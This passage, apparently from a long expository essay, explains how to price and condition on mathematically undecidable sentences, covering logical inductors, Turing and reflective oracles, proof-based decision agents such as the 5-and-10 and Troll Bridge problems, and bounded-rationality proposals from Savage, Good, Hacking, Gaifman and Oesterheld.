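Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose looking for a weaker kind of probability, in which one can combine infinitely many events only if a program can list them. That restriction isn't enough by itself, because a program can list the sentences "some number up to n has P". The definition of a probability measure would also have to change, and they leave open what should replace it. They also don't explain how the market prices sentences like H, for which neither side has a winning program.

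These questions still seem to be open. Pallavi Sudhir's website lists the betting project as current, but lists the new version of probability theory among ideas deferred because they aren't urgent. The pair's later papers apply markets to other problems. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) is about AI systems that choose their actions through an internal market, and *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) is about pricing information when the buyer knows less about it than the seller does.

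One place they suggest looking for an answer is Giorgi Japaridze's logic, in which formulas stand for tasks instead of statements. *Computability logic* (Japaridze, 2019) describes each task as a game between a machine and its environment. A machine can accomplish the task if it wins however the environment behaves. The environment doesn't have to be a program, unlike an agent in the betting market.

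The logic has separate symbols for two readings of "every" and "some". On the classical reading, nobody makes a move, and the machine wins H because H is true. On the other reading, the players must name the numbers, and no machine can always win. The logic can therefore express both facts about H, whereas a share in H has only one price. Under Japaridze's rules, a player loses if they have to choose a number and never do. This determines who wins when a player stalls, but it doesn't set a date for a bookmaker to pay.

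## What does it mean to condition on an independent sentence or an oracle's answer?

Ann may care about an independent sentence mainly because of what it would tell her about other sentences. Suppose she wants to know what to pay for Goodstein's theorem on the assumption that PA is consistent. The standard answer is the conditional probability, which is also the fair price of a bet that both sides call off if the assumption is false:

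P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Earlier, Ann put weight 0.90 on completions of PA where both sentences hold and 0.05 on those where only Con(PA) holds. Given Con(PA), she should pay 0.90/0.95, or about 95 cents, for a bet on Goodstein's theorem. Bob put 0.01 on each, so he should pay 50 cents.

The formula is undefined if PA refutes B, because the coherent prices of B and of "A and B" are then both zero, and the formula divides one by the other. An independent sentence doesn't cause this problem in a logical inductor, at least in the limit, because its price converges to a value above zero.

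On any given day, the ratio can still be absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market that by day 17 hasn't yet learned how "and" works for two sentences, A and B. It prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which would give A a conditional probability of 1,200%. They therefore cap the ratio at 100%. They also set it to 100% whenever B's price is zero, mostly for convenience, though one could also justify this on the grounds that a contradiction implies everything.

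### Conditioning a whole market

Take a logical inductor for some theory and replace every price with the price conditional on a sentence ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the new prices form a logical inductor for the theory plus ψ, so everything they prove about logical inductors also holds for the conditional prices.

The proof replaces a conditional bet with a combination of ordinary ones. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents and ψ costs 60 cents, so the price of φ conditional on ψ is 50 cents. A trader buys one share in "φ and ψ" for 30 cents and sells half a share in ψ for 30 cents, so the two trades together cost nothing.

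| World | Value of the share bought | Owed on the half share sold | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ is false | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| ψ and φ are both true | $1 | $0.50 | +$0.50 |
| ψ is true and φ is false | $0 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |

In worlds where ψ is true, this is the same as buying φ for 50 cents. In other worlds, the bundle gains and loses nothing. If a trader could exploit the conditional prices, a second trader could copy its trades in the original market with bundles like this one. The second trader would make the same gains in worlds where ψ is true and lose nothing elsewhere, so it would exploit the original market, which is impossible. To account for the cap, the second trader stops buying when the cap holds the conditional price down to $1. It misses no profit by stopping, because no share is worth more than $1.

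The theorem also holds if the theory refutes ψ, but only trivially. Once the refutation is on the list of theorems, no plausible world remains in which ψ is true, so no trader can make unlimited gains. Any prices would therefore count as a logical inductor for the inconsistent theory that results from adding ψ.

We can also add a new sentence to the condition every day, as long as a polynomial-time program lists the sentences and they are consistent with the theory. For example, conditioning a logical inductor for pure logic on the axioms of PA, one after another, gives a logical inductor for PA. If Ann only conditions a fixed set of prices on the theorems Bob announces, he can order them so that her price for an independent sentence goes up and down forever. But a logical inductor's conditional prices converge even if Bob's program reads them before choosing the next theorem, because the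 underlying prices keep changing as well.

### Assuming that PA is consistent, or that it isn't

If PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add either Con(PA) or its negation. A logical inductor for PA therefore has well-behaved prices conditional on either sentence. The table shows the limits of some of these prices, assuming that ZFC is also consistent.

| Sentence | Limiting price given Con(PA) | Limiting price given "PA is inconsistent" |
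|---|---|---|
| PA is consistent | $1 | $0 |
| PA + Con(PA) is consistent | Between $0 and $1 | $0 |
| Goodstein's theorem | Between $0 and $1 | $0 |
| ZFC is consistent | Between $0 and $1 | $0 |
| PA has a contradiction with at most a million symbols | $0 | $0 |

The zeros in the last column follow from theorems of PA. For instance, PA proves that ZFC can derive whatever PA can, so if PA is inconsistent, ZFC is too.

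The last row shows that conditioning on "PA is inconsistent" differs from conditioning on somebody finding a contradiction tomorrow, which is what people would normally have in mind. That contradiction would have a specific length, and PA rules out each specific length, so the limiting price is zero and Ann can't condition on it. While the price is still above zero, she can calculate a ratio, but the theorem guarantees nothing about it. Ann can condition on a contradiction only if she doesn't specify its length, and then her prices describe non-standard models.

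### What an oracle could settle

Ann's conditional prices would become ordinary prices if some bookmaker could find out whether ψ is true. In 1939, Alan Turing introduced the *oracle*, an imagined device that answers questions no program can answer. The best-known example is a *halting oracle*, which reports whether any given program halts.

A halting oracle could immediately settle any bet on a Σ1 or Π1 sentence. For Goldbach's conjecture, the bookmaker writes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, then asks the oracle whether the program halts. For Con(PA), the bookmaker does the same with a program that searches for a contradiction in PA.

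Sentences with two quantifiers are harder. For Goodstein's theorem, the bookmaker could ask whether the sequence from 4 reaches 0, then the sequence from 5, and so on. Every answer would be yes, but the bookmaker would never finish asking. Adding the answers to PA as axioms wouldn't help either, because PA doesn't prove Goodstein's theorem even with every true Π1 sentence as an extra axiom.

The bookmaker needs an oracle that can tell whether a program halts when that program uses a halting oracle. One such program searches for a starting number whose Goodstein sequence never reaches 0, and it halts exactly if Goodstein's theorem is false. Logicians call the step from one oracle to a halting oracle for programs that use it a *Turing jump*. Emil Post showed in the 1940s that each jump makes it possible to decide sentences with one more level of quantifiers.

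| Oracle | Settles all bets on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Halting oracle | Σ1 and Π1 sentences | Con(PA) |
| After one more jump | Σ2 and Π2 sentences | The twin prime conjecture |
| After two more jumps | Σ3 and Π3 sentences | "This program halts on all but finitely many inputs" |

No finite number of jumps settles all of arithmetic. If an oracle could answer every halting question about programs that use it, we could write a program that uses the oracle to check whether the program itself will halt, then does the opposite. So the oracle can never answer every halting question about these programs, and the questions it can't answer are also sentences of arithmetic, one level up. An oracle that combined all the finite levels would settle every sentence of arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic could define its answers.

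Even that oracle wouldn't help with CH, because forcing can change whether CH holds without changing the whole numbers, and so without changing any of the oracle's answers. A halting oracle could report whether ZFC with some extra axiom proves CH, but not whether the axiom is true.

You can condition a logical inductor on any finite set of an oracle's answers, since a program can store them in a list. The closure theorem doesn't cover conditioning on all the answers of a halting oracle, because no program can list all the programs that never halt.

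### An agent that asks what it can prove

An agent can also use a halting oracle to make decisions. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes an agent that Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov designed to do this. Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates an action by what follows if the agent's program returns it.

They apply it to *Newcomb's problem*. A player faces two boxes and can take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is otherwise empty.

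Here the whole situation is a program U, which contains the agent's program A. A returns 1 to take only the second box, or 2 to take both. U puts $1,000 in the first box, then runs A to predict its choice. If A returns 1, U puts $1,000,000 in the second box; if A returns 2, U leaves it empty. U then runs A again and pays out whatever is in the box or boxes A chose. The prediction is always right because both runs of A give the same result.

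The agent has the text of both programs and relies on a theory S, such as PA. It uses the halting oracle to find out whether S proves a given sentence, by asking whether a search for a proof would halt. It then follows three steps:

1. If S proves "A does not return a" for some action a, return a immediately.
2. For each action a, find an amount u for which S proves "if A returns a, then U pays u". If there is no such amount for some action, give up.
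3. Return the action with the largest amount.

(Slepnev's own instruction for giving up is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".)

The seemingly perverse first step deals with a problem in the second. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If S proved that A does not return 1, it would also prove "if A returns 1, then U pays $0", and the same statement with $42 or any other amount. The agent could learn nothing from these *vacuous* conditionals about what the action is worth.

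The first lemma is that S proves the two conditionals we would expect, $1,000,000 for action 1 and $1,000 for action 2. This follows from the text of U alone. If A returns 1, U puts $1,000,000 in the second box and pays that out. If A returns 2, U leaves the second box empty and pays $1,000 + $0.

The second lemma is that if S proves only truths, it proves no other amount for either action. Suppose S also proved "if A returns 1, then U pays $42". U can't pay both $42 and $1,000,000, so S would prove that A does not return 1. But then the first step would make A return 1, or return 2 if it had already found a proof that A does not return 2. Either way, S would have proved something false. The same argument works for action 2.

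The first step therefore never applies, and the second finds exactly $1,000,000 and $1,000. The agent takes only the second box and receives $1,000,000.

The rule in the first step makes the agent's action independent of S. If S proved that A returns 1, it would prove that A does not return 2, and the agent would have returned 2. So S can't prove which action the agent takes, even though we can. Both "A returns 1" and "A returns 2" are consistent with S, and a logical inductor for S would keep both at positive prices. Conditional on "A returns 2", the inductor's price for "U pays $1,000" would tend to $1, although the agent never takes both boxes.

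### Why the theory has to be sound

The argument assumes that S is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths. Slepnev's post originally said that a violation would make S inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only make S unsound.

The difference matters if S is PA plus "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent, but it proves that it is inconsistent, and therefore that it proves every sentence. Suppose the first step checks action 1 before action 2. S then proves "S proves that A does not return 1", and so proves that A returns 1. S therefore proves that A does not return 2.

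The oracle, however, reports what S really proves. S is consistent, so it doesn't prove that A does not return 1, and the agent moves on to action 2. The agent finds the proof that it won't take both boxes, takes them, and gets $1,000. Anyone who uses this agent has to trust that its theory is sound, which the theory can't prove. S can't even prove the second lemma's conclusion, because that conclusion would imply that S is consistent.

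### Five dollars or ten

The *5-and-10 problem* is the easiest place to see what happens without the first step. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and nothing else depends on its choice. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how an agent that looks for proofs in PA can end up taking the $5.

Suppose the agent tries possible amounts for each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove the action yields. It tries $5 first for the $5 bill, and $0 before $10 for the $10 bill.

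The argument uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955: if PA proves "if PA proves X, then X", then PA proves X. Let X be "the agent takes the $5", and suppose PA proves X. PA then proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, and so proves the vacuous conditional "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". The agent tries $0 first, so it records $0 for the $10 bill. It records $5 for the other bill and takes it. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, and the agent does take the $5.

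The agent never makes a false inference. The conditional about the $10 is true precisely because the agent acts on it.

The first step in Slepnev and Nesov's procedure prevents this, because a proof that the agent won't take the $10 would make it take the $10. People call this *playing chicken with the universe*. Benson-Tilsen proves that a simple agent of this kind can guarantee the best payoff only by starting the search for every action with an amount at least as high as any possible payoff. A proof that it won't take some action would then make it record that amount and take the action, as the first step does. The agent in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) has the same safeguard without a separate rule, because it goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst.

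Benson-Tilsen isn't fully satisfied with this. The agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program.

### Oracles that answer questions about their users

Another limitation of a halting oracle is that it would let an agent predict an ordinary program, but not another agent with the same oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, make this point about the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and the first wins if the choices match. A further Turing jump, which adds an oracle for the halting of programs that use the first oracle, only postpones the problem. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same difficulty for prediction. The jump makes the best predictor for the old class of programs computable,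 but it also creates a larger class whose best predictor is not computable even with the new oracle.

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can toss coins and can query the oracle themselves. Given a program M and a threshold p, the question is whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. If M always returns 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

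A program can ask the oracle whether it returns 1 with probability above 50%, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would always return 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always return 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the only solution is for the oracle to answer yes exactly half the time. The program then returns 1 with probability 50%, which is the threshold where random answers are allowed.

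Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs. If players choose their actions by asking it which one is better for them, they play a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time.

A reflective oracle would be a poor source of odds on independent sentences. If PA is consistent, a program that searches for contradictions in PA and returns 1 if it finds one will never return anything. In the definition Kusum uses, the oracle answers as if such a program returned 1 with some probability q, where q must be at least the true probability of a 1 and at most 100% minus the true probability of a 0. Here both true probabilities are zero, so q could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the oracle's answers needn't reveal whether PA is consistent.

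*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that this weakness is general. It constructs a reflective oracle that an ordinary program can approximate with estimates that converge to the right probabilities. If a program could solve the halting problem with whichever reflective oracle it was given, it could use this one to calculate the oracle's answers closely enough to predict them. A program could then predict the oracle's answer about it and do the opposite, without tossing a coin, and the oracle's answer would be wrong.

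### Conditioning on an act that never happens

Reflective oracles don't solve the 5-and-10 problem for an *evidential* agent, which chooses the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. If the agent is certain to take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero. Its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is then 0/0, and if the agent substitutes a low number for this undefined value, it will keep taking the $5.

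Jessica Taylor, a co-author of both papers on reflective oracles, observed that this bad outcome is very unstable. If the agent takes the $10 with any small positive probability ε, its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is 10ε/ε = $10. Taylor therefore defined the conditional on an act of probability zero as the limit of the conditionals on that act as its probability approaches zero.

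The construction starts with a finite set of programs. They may toss coins, but each must always halt and return 0 or 1, and may ask the oracle only about programs in the set. There are then finitely many possible questions, and a *conditional oracle* is a table with an answer to each. An agent with two actions can ask which one gives it the better chance of winning, conditional on taking it. (A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and coin tosses can represent payoffs in between.)

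Taylor considers probability distributions over these tables. A distribution is *fully mixed* if every table has positive probability. In the 5-and-10 problem, some tables make the agent take the $5 and others make it take the $10, so a fully mixed distribution gives both actions positive probability, and conditioning on either one means dividing by that probability as usual.

A distribution D *leads to* a distribution E if some sequence of fully mixed distributions D₁, D₂, … approaches D and some sequence E₁, E₂, … approaches E, where each Eᵢ is a distribution over tables of correct answers to the conditional questions about Dᵢ. D also leads to averages of such limits E. A distribution is *reflective* if it leads to itself.

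Taylor proves that every finite set of programs of this kind has a reflective distribution, and that in the 5-and-10 problem the agent takes the $10 with probability 1 under every such distribution. Both actions have positive probability under each Dᵢ, and the agent does better conditional on taking the $10. The agent therefore takes the $10 with probability 1 under every Eᵢ, and also under the limits and their averages.

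Taylor hoped to handle more than two actions by splitting the choice among several two-action agents, but found a counterexample. In it, the first agent can end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to a second agent, which chooses between payoffs of ½ and 1. Under one reflective distribution, the first agent passes control and the second always chooses ½.

This is possible because a distribution over whole tables can link the two agents' choices. Suppose that throughout the sequence, the first agent ends the game in 60% of the rare cases where the second would choose 1, and hardly ever otherwise. The second agent's expected payoff conditional on choosing 1 is then only 0.4, so choosing ½ looks better. In the limit, the second agent never chooses 1 and the first never ends the game, but the 60% chance of ending the game conditional on a choice of 1 still determines the result. Taking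 a limit gives a value to a conditional probability that would otherwise be 0/0, but that value can depend on the sequence.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar problem with making an agent slightly random. Suppose an agent takes the best action only when cosmic rays have damaged it. If we condition on its taking that action, it has been damaged and ought to pay to be reset. The conditional probability is well defined, but it mostly reflects why the agent would act so unusually.

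### Does the condition describe the right world?

A similar objection applies to Slepnev and Nesov's agent, even when its theory is sound. Suppose the agent uses PA and can choose between a sure $1 and a free bet that pays $1,000,000 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise. PA is consistent, so the agent should take the bet, but whether it takes the bet depends on which action it checks first in its first step.

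If the first step checks the sure dollar first, the agent takes the bet, as it should. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that the agent refuses the dollar, and the agent would then take the dollar. PA can therefore prove that if the agent takes the bet, then PA is consistent and the bet pays $1,000,000.

If the first step checks the bet first, an inconsistent PA would make the agent take the bet instead. Suppose PA proves that the bet, if taken, pays nothing. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that the agent refuses the bet, because it would then also prove its own consistency. The agent therefore goes on to compare $0 with $1 and takes the dollar. So the agent takes the bet only if PA is inconsistent, in which case the bet does pay nothing. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the bet pays nothing if taken, and the agent takes the $1.

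Both conditionals are true, and neither is vacuous in PA. But in the second case, every completion of PA in which the agent takes the bet also includes the sentence "PA is inconsistent." A logical inductor for PA that conditions on "the agent takes the bet" would therefore price Con(PA) at $0 in the limit. That price is correct for those completions, but the agent needs to know what the bet would pay given that PA is in fact consistent.

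*Troll Bridge* describes a problem of the same kind, in which a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it because the agent's own logic is inconsistent. It compares this to the Smoking Lesion, a standard problem in which a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, though smoking is harmless. An agent that conditions on its own action refuses to smoke and, for similar reasons, refuses to cross the bridge. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that an agent can solve the problem by using a separate notion of what would happen if it crossed. It is harder to do this while still giving probability 1 to everything proved and 0 to everything refuted.

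Soares and Fallenstein raise a related doubt about judging other programs. Suppose a program always returns "Low", and we ask what would have happened if it had returned "Medium". PA proves that the program doesn't return "Medium", so PA also proves that if it did, the outcome would be the best possible. The rule about playing chicken doesn't help, because this program doesn't follow it. They think it is not at all obvious that logical implication is the right way to answer such questions, or even that the questions are meaningful.

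In other cases, no payoff is provable. Suppose the agent uses ZFC and the free bet is on CH. The agent's choice depends only on what ZFC proves, which is a matter of arithmetic, so assuming that it takes the bet can't help ZFC prove or refute CH. The agent finds no provable payoff for the bet and gives up. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested assigning a value of zero to actions with no provable payoff. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal, because it would turn down a free bet of $1,000,000 on CH, and another on not-CH, to get one cent.

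## How should an agent choose when its payoff turns on logic it cannot settle?

Slepnev and Nesov's agent gives up when it can't prove what an action would pay. People usually choose without such proofs, weighting each payoff by how likely they think it is. Suppose Ann can have $60 for certain, or $100 if PA is consistent. To maximize her expected winnings, she should take the second option if she thinks PA is more than 60% likely to be consistent.

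The standard theory of choice gives an agent very little freedom in assigning probabilities to mathematical facts. Even once she has a probability, she has to find out when a bet of "$100 if Peano arithmetic is consistent" would pay out.

### Why the standard theory requires knowing every theorem

In expected-utility theory, an agent lists the possible states of the world, multiplies the value of an action's outcome in each state by that state's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. The states have to be logically possible, so a theorem is true in all of them and the agent must assign it probability 1, however hard it is to prove. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*.

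Leonard Savage, who built the best-known version of the theory, raised the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Someone who must bet on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

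Anyone who isn't logically omniscient is open to a Dutch book. Suppose Ann will buy or sell shares in "the 10^100th digit of π is a 9" at 10 cents, and Bob has computed the digit. If it is a 4, he sells her a share and keeps the 10 cents. She loses in every logically possible state, because there is none where the digit is a 9. When Ann priced A and not-A at 40 cents each, Bob could profit without knowing anything about A, but here he profits only because he knows a theorem she doesn't, which is little evidence that she reasoned badly.

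Someone who knows every theorem of PA may still give Con(PA) any probability. But ZFC proves Con(PA), so anyone who has to respect every theorem of ZFC must give it 100% and take the bet.

Omniscience can also be impossible in principle. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a sure 50 cents and an option that pays $1 if the agent's own program, facing this very choice, takes the 50 cents. An agent that knew every logical fact would know what its program does, but no agent can both know what it will do here and choose the option it considers best. If it knew that it takes the 50 cents, the other option would be worth $1 and would be the better choice. If it knew that it takes the other option, that option would be worth nothing and the 50 cents would be better.

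### Weakening coherence

I. J. Good suggested in 1950 that two equivalent sentences need the same probability only once somebody has seen that they are equivalent. Probabilities can then change through thinking alone, and Good later called them *dynamic probabilities*. They can't obey the usual laws of probability at every moment because, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains, satisfying those laws itself takes computation. Good also distinguished perfect "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and effort that deliberation takes, as Russell and Subramanian recall in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*.

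In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed changing what counts as possible. A case is possible for Ann if she doesn't know that it fails to hold, and she needn't know everything that follows from what she knows. Her bets count against her only if they lose in every case that is possible *for her*. Suppose she is checking a logical formula with a four-row truth table and has found it true in the first three rows. The case where it fails in the last row is still possible for her, even if the formula is a logical truth, so she may price a $1 bet on the formula at 90 cents.

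Haim Gaifman's 2004 version limits the rules by which one probability constrains another, so Ann's prices have to respect only a restricted set of inferences. If "the digit is a 9" is false, PA proves it equivalent to 1 + 1 = 3, but the proof uses inferences far outside that set, so the two sentences can have different prices. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, also seeks a model of fair bets on unproved statements, drawing on the theory of algorithms as well as probability.

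Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, object that repairs like Hacking's and Gaifman's lack a decision theory, so Ann still doesn't know what to do with her modified probabilities. They also find restricted rules like Gaifman's too strict, since a person may be ignorant of more than the rules allow. They exempt Hacking's proposal from this second objection, but ask what difference remains between coherent and incoherent prices if each person decides what is possible.

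Good suggested that a statistician could avoid knowing too much by employing an assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge". Suppose the statistician knows π only as far as 3.14159 and wants the next digit. A random point in a circle falls inside an inscribed square with probability 2/π. The assistant draws 10^16 random points and reports how many fell inside "a region", without saying what the region is. The statistician can then treat the unknown proportion as an ordinary uncertain quantity, and ends up more than 99.9% sure that it lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant, who knows that the proportion is 2/π, can report that the sixth decimal of π is a 2.

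The statistician's probabilities stay coherent because the assistant has hidden the fact that would have made them incoherent. But somebody has to work out which substitute question the assistant should ask. Nobody knows of a similar sampling method for Con(PA). Random derivations might turn up a contradiction, but they could never rule one out.

### Measuring how incoherent a price is

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to keep de Finetti's betting game and measure how incoherent the odds are. Rounding probabilities to ten decimal places or to two can produce incoherent odds, but rounding to two is surely worse. Their *rate of incoherence* is the profit Bob can guarantee himself, divided by an *escrow*, a sum that reflects the size of the bets.

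Take Ann's prices of 40 cents for A and 40 cents for not-A. Bob buys one share of each and is certain to gain 20 cents. If we add up the escrows for the two bets, the rate depends on whose risk the escrow covers:

| Escrow for each bet | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The most Ann could lose on it (60 cents) | $1.20 | 17% |
| The most Bob could lose on it (40 cents) | $0.80 | 25% |
| The stake (a share's full $1) | $2.00 | 10% |

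For mathematical facts, Seidenfeld and colleagues use the stake as the escrow. Ann's loss on a digit of π is the same in every possible state, so it is also the most she could lose, and the first method would give a rate of 100% whether her price was wrong by one cent or by 90. Using the stake instead makes the rate for a single share the difference between her price and the share's true value. If she charges 70 cents for Con(PA) and ZFC's theorems count, the share is worth $1 in every state and her rate is 30%. If only PA's theorems count, 70 cents is coherent and her rate is zero.

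The method also helps Ann choose prices for further bets. Suppose she is pricing a contract that pays $1 if A is true and 50 cents if it is false. Multiplying the payouts by her existing prices gives 0.4 × $1 + 0.4 × $0.50 = 60 cents. But if she charges that, Bob can buy the contract and half a share in not-A for a total of 80 cents, and collect $1 whatever happens. Ann's largest possible losses on those two bets are 40 and 30 cents, so her rate of loss rises from 17% to 0.20/0.70, or 29%. By a theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues, any price from 70 to 80 cents keeps the rate at 17%. For called-off bets, the ordinary formula for conditional probability always gives an acceptable price, so Ann has reason to use it even while her other prices are incoherent.

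She can also learn the value of 2/π. She may start with incoherent weights on its possible values, but if she uses correct probabilities for the random points and updates in the usual way, her beliefs almost certainly concentrate on the true value and her rate tends to zero.

A low rate is still a poor guide to the right price. Suppose Ann prices each of the ten possible values of a digit at 10 cents. Bob, who knows the digit, buys the winning share and gains 90 cents on a $1 stake. If Ann had priced all ten at 50 cents, he could gain only 50 cents per dollar staked. Her rate would be lower with stakes added up, even though the ten shares would cost $5 together and exactly one would pay.

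### Expected values in a logical inductor

Logical induction supplies both prices and a way of averaging with them. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of any quantity X between 0 and 1 that the theory proves to have exactly one value. With precision k, it is

(1/k) × [price of "X > 0" + price of "X > 1/k" + … + price of "X > (k − 1)/k"].

On day n they set k to n, so the precision improves as the prices do.

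Let X be a tenth of some far digit of π, and suppose a bet on each of the digit's ten possible values costs 10 cents. With k = 10, the price of "X > 0" is 90 cents, the price of "X > 1/10" is 80 cents, and so on down to zero. These prices add up to $4.50. Dividing by k gives an expected value of 0.45 for X, so the expected digit is 4.5.

The definition above keeps the expected value of X from exceeding 1, because each of the k terms contributes at most 1/k. The more obvious method, multiplying each possible value by its price and adding the results, doesn't guarantee this. An inductor that hasn't yet learned that the digit is unique might price both "it is an 8" and "it is a 9" at 60 cents. The expected value of X would then be at least 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.02, which is more than X can ever be.

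The expected values converge to averages over the completions of the theory. For a quantity that is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, the expected value tends to the limiting price of Con(PA). If that price is 70 cents, a bet that pays $100 if PA is consistent is worth $70.

Suppose a bet pays $1/n, where n is the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction in PA, and pays nothing if PA is consistent. The inductor assigns a 30% probability to PA being inconsistent, yet the expected prize tends to zero. In the completions where PA is inconsistent, n is greater than every ordinary number, so the prize is smaller than any ordinary fraction of a cent.

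### Sixty dollars or a hundred

Ann can compare her two options once she knows how the $100 would be paid. Suppose she is 99% sure that PA is consistent, doesn't mind waiting, and expects somebody to find a contradiction if there is one.

| How the contract pays the $100 | Value to Ann | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| When somebody proves Con(PA) in PA | 0.01 × $100 = $1 | The $60 |
| When somebody proves Con(PA) in ZFC | $100 | The bet |
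| At once, but she returns it if anyone finds a contradiction in PA | 0.99 × $100 = $99 | The bet |
| As 100 shares that she can sell at an inductor's price of 70 cents | $70 | The bet |

Her opinion of PA is the same in every row. In the first, she would be paid only if PA were inconsistent, since a consistent PA can't prove Con(PA). In the last, her opinion doesn't matter, because she can sell the shares to someone who disagrees with her. A different logical inductor might price the shares at 50 cents, and then she should take the $60.

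An agent whose only opinions are the inductor's prices must be just as careful about which event it is pricing. PA proves that "PA proves Con(PA)" is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", so the pay-on-proof contract seems worth $30 to this agent, and the pay-and-reclaim contract $70. But if both contracts cover only proofs of up to k symbols, for some enormous k, the values become $0 and $100 in the limit, because PA can check all of these proofs.

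The deadline therefore adds $30 to the value of the pay-and-reclaim contract, no matter how far off it is. If the sure amount were $80 instead of $60, the deadline would change the agent's choice. But the extra $30 covers only contradictions longer than every possible deadline, which nobody could ever present to claim the money back. An agent that wants cash should use the prices with the deadline.

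### Learning from payoffs that do arrive

Oesterheld and colleagues approach the problem without assigning probabilities to sentences. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. In each round it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then sees the actual reward, a number from 0 to 1. The theory never refers to the rewards the other options would have given.

The agent also listens to *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward. It must meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must go on testing it by following its advice in some rounds. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the running total of

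reward − promise

over those tests falls without limit.

For example, suppose the agent can choose in round t between a sure amount x and a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises x. Since that choice always pays x, the agent's estimate must be at least x in all but finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, taking the digit earns slightly more on average than this hypothesis promises, so the estimate must also approach at least ½. Since estimates can't exceed rewards on average, the agent must earn the larger of x and ½, which requires nearly always taking the digit when x is below ½ and the sure amount when x is above ½.

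An auction produces such an agent. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance whose sum over time is unlimited, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards on average in the long run.

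If the agent can efficiently identify an option worth at least a given amount in each round, it is guaranteed to earn at least that much on average in the long run. It therefore learns to take the sure 50 cents in the puzzle about its own program, and to take only the second box in Newcomb's problem. The guarantee does not cover any particular round. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell us what odds to offer on Goldbach's conjecture.

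All of this depends on the agent seeing its rewards. Suppose it is offered Ann's choice every day, scaled to 0.6 for certain or 1 if PA is consistent, and the second option pays only once PA proves its own consistency. If we record a reward of 0 whenever nothing has arrived, a hypothesis that predicts 1 from the second option loses a full point at every test. The agent therefore learns to take the 0.6 almost every time. That is right if it wants cash, but it would learn the same thing whether the sentence was true, false or without a truth value.

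If we leave the reward blank instead, the tests no longer produce a record. The agent then can't check its own estimates, and it has no grounds for rejecting either a hypothesis that promises 1 or one that promises 0.7. Granting the reward at once and reclaiming it later causes a different difficulty, because the guarantee holds only for rewards that are final. The agent receives 1 every day and learns to take the bet, but if a contradiction turns up after a thousand days, it has to return a thousand rewards that the theory has already counted.

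### A coin made of logic

Sometimes the payoff depends on a logical fact that the agent has already learned. In Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, a perfectly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks Ann for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if she would have handed over the $100 after tails. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing.

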